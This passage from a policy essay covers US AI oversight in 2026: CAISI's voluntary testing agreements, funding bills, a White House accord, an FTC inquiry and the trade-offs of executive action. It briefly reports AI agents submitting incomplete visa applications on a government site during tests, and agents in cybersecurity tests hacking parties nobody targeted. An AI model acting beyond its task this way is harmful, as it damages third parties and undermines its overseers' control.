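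CAISI has kept its access to developers and extended it to more companies. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to a NIST count reported in Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026). Developers can give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards might otherwise hide.

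All of this testing depends on the developers' consent. CAISI can't compel a company to hand over a model or to delay a release because of what it finds.

Its management has been much less stable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, which left federal AI oversight without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By August Congress was asking why the office had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

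In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the federal AI testing office to the White House. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that officials there could soften findings to please the industry. Supporters thought the move could bring the office more attention and money. Both could happen, and if the findings stay unpublished, outsiders won't be able to tell whether anyone has softened them. The administration has also renamed the office again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

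Congress could settle some of this by statute. The House Science Committee voted unanimously for a CAISI bill on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

| | Annual funding | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Current appropriation | Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2026 |
| Committee's bill | $20 million | 2027–2032 |
| Obernolte's amendment, withdrawn | $100 million | Same |
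| Text reported in November | $100 million | 2027–2029 |

Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient" but admitted that nobody yet knew the right amount. Britain's equivalent office gets about $80 million a year. The November figure comes from Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), which reports that House Republicans hoped to pass their summer AI legislation before 3 January. It would authorize $300 million over its whole period, compared with $120 million in the committee's bill.

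All the proposed amounts are *authorizations*, which permit spending but don't provide any money.

### What the 2023 order lost

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, went further than voluntary testing. It required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results, under the Defense Production Act, a statute on industrial production for national defense. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. It never finalized the rule, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

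CAISI survived the order's repeal because the Commerce Department chose to keep it and the developers continued to cooperate voluntarily. The reporting duty ended because Congress had not written it into law and companies had no reason to keep reporting once the government stopped asking.

A statute could require CAISI to publish its findings, define its mission and specify whom its director reports to. A president couldn't then change these provisions by a memo or an informal request to staff. But a statute wouldn't guarantee that the office could do its work. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment by defunding it, without repealing the law that created it.

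### The White House Accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company promised four things:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for hacking that nobody intended;
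- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest.

Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It says its steps might become law "over time", as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes. Biden had used the same method, obtaining voluntary promises from AI companies in July and September 2023. The requirement for outside auditors could be useful, but the government doesn't choose the auditor or set a common test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore meet the requirement by hiring a lenient auditor.

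Officials met the six companies again on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they "will aim" to have board committees review compliance by the same date. None of these dates had passed by 4 December, so it was too early to judge compliance. The dates make it possible to identify a company that does nothing, if the companies or the White House publish the auditors' names and findings.

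The Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump created on 4 October, said that reporting and fixing AI incidents was a national security duty and not voluntary. The statement followed the news that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during tests. But the force named no penalty and no way to monitor companies, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

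Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, said it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Truly mandatory reporting would need a statute. The task force's recommendations are due around 1 February 2027.

### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC can already sue AI developers for deceptive practices, such as false claims about a product's safety. It can also sue them for unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

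The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later, it sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each is more than 50 pages long and demands records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The same article reports that the FTC also intends to question executives under oath. The investigation is not a finding that either company broke the law.

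The FTC's consumer protection powers are poorly suited to some AI dangers. A breach like the one at Hugging Face mainly harms another business, so the FTC would have to connect it to consumers or to a claim the developer had made. The agency also usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act.

A settlement with OpenAI could still legally bind one frontier developer to undergo audits without a new AI law. In data security cases, the FTC has often required companies to accept outside assessments for up to 20 years, with fines for breaking the agreement. The Accord might even help the FTC, because a company that advertised its compliance while ignoring its promises could be deceiving customers.

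FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone. He also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Holding both roles could help the government coordinate, but it makes it harder to believe that the FTC would pursue a company the president wanted to protect.

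### When executive action is worth seeking

Speed is the best argument for making AI safety policy through agencies rather than Congress. The remote-access rule took effect three days after its release, while the AI OVERWATCH Act still wasn't law almost a year after its introduction. The Commerce Department also didn't need a new law to put export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June. Agencies can also use classified information and revise a technical threshold when it becomes outdated. Their expertise is a weaker argument in practice, given CAISI's small budget and the shortage of specialists at Commerce's export agency.

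Executive action also tends not to last, but how much this matters depends on the chance of getting something better. Suppose an executive rule would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year and last two years, until the next president takes office. It would prevent $200 million in total. A statute that did the same for 20 years would prevent $2 billion, but if it had only a 10% chance of passing, its expected value would also be $200 million. Advocates can pursue both, unless the executive rule leads Congress to think it no longer needs to act. The Accord could have this effect even though it is not binding.

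Privileged access is harder to defend than formal comments because a private meeting with the president may leave no record for rivals and courts to examine. Safety advocates who get such a meeting have the same advantage over everyone else that Huang had, and the next visitor can persuade the president to reverse what they gained.
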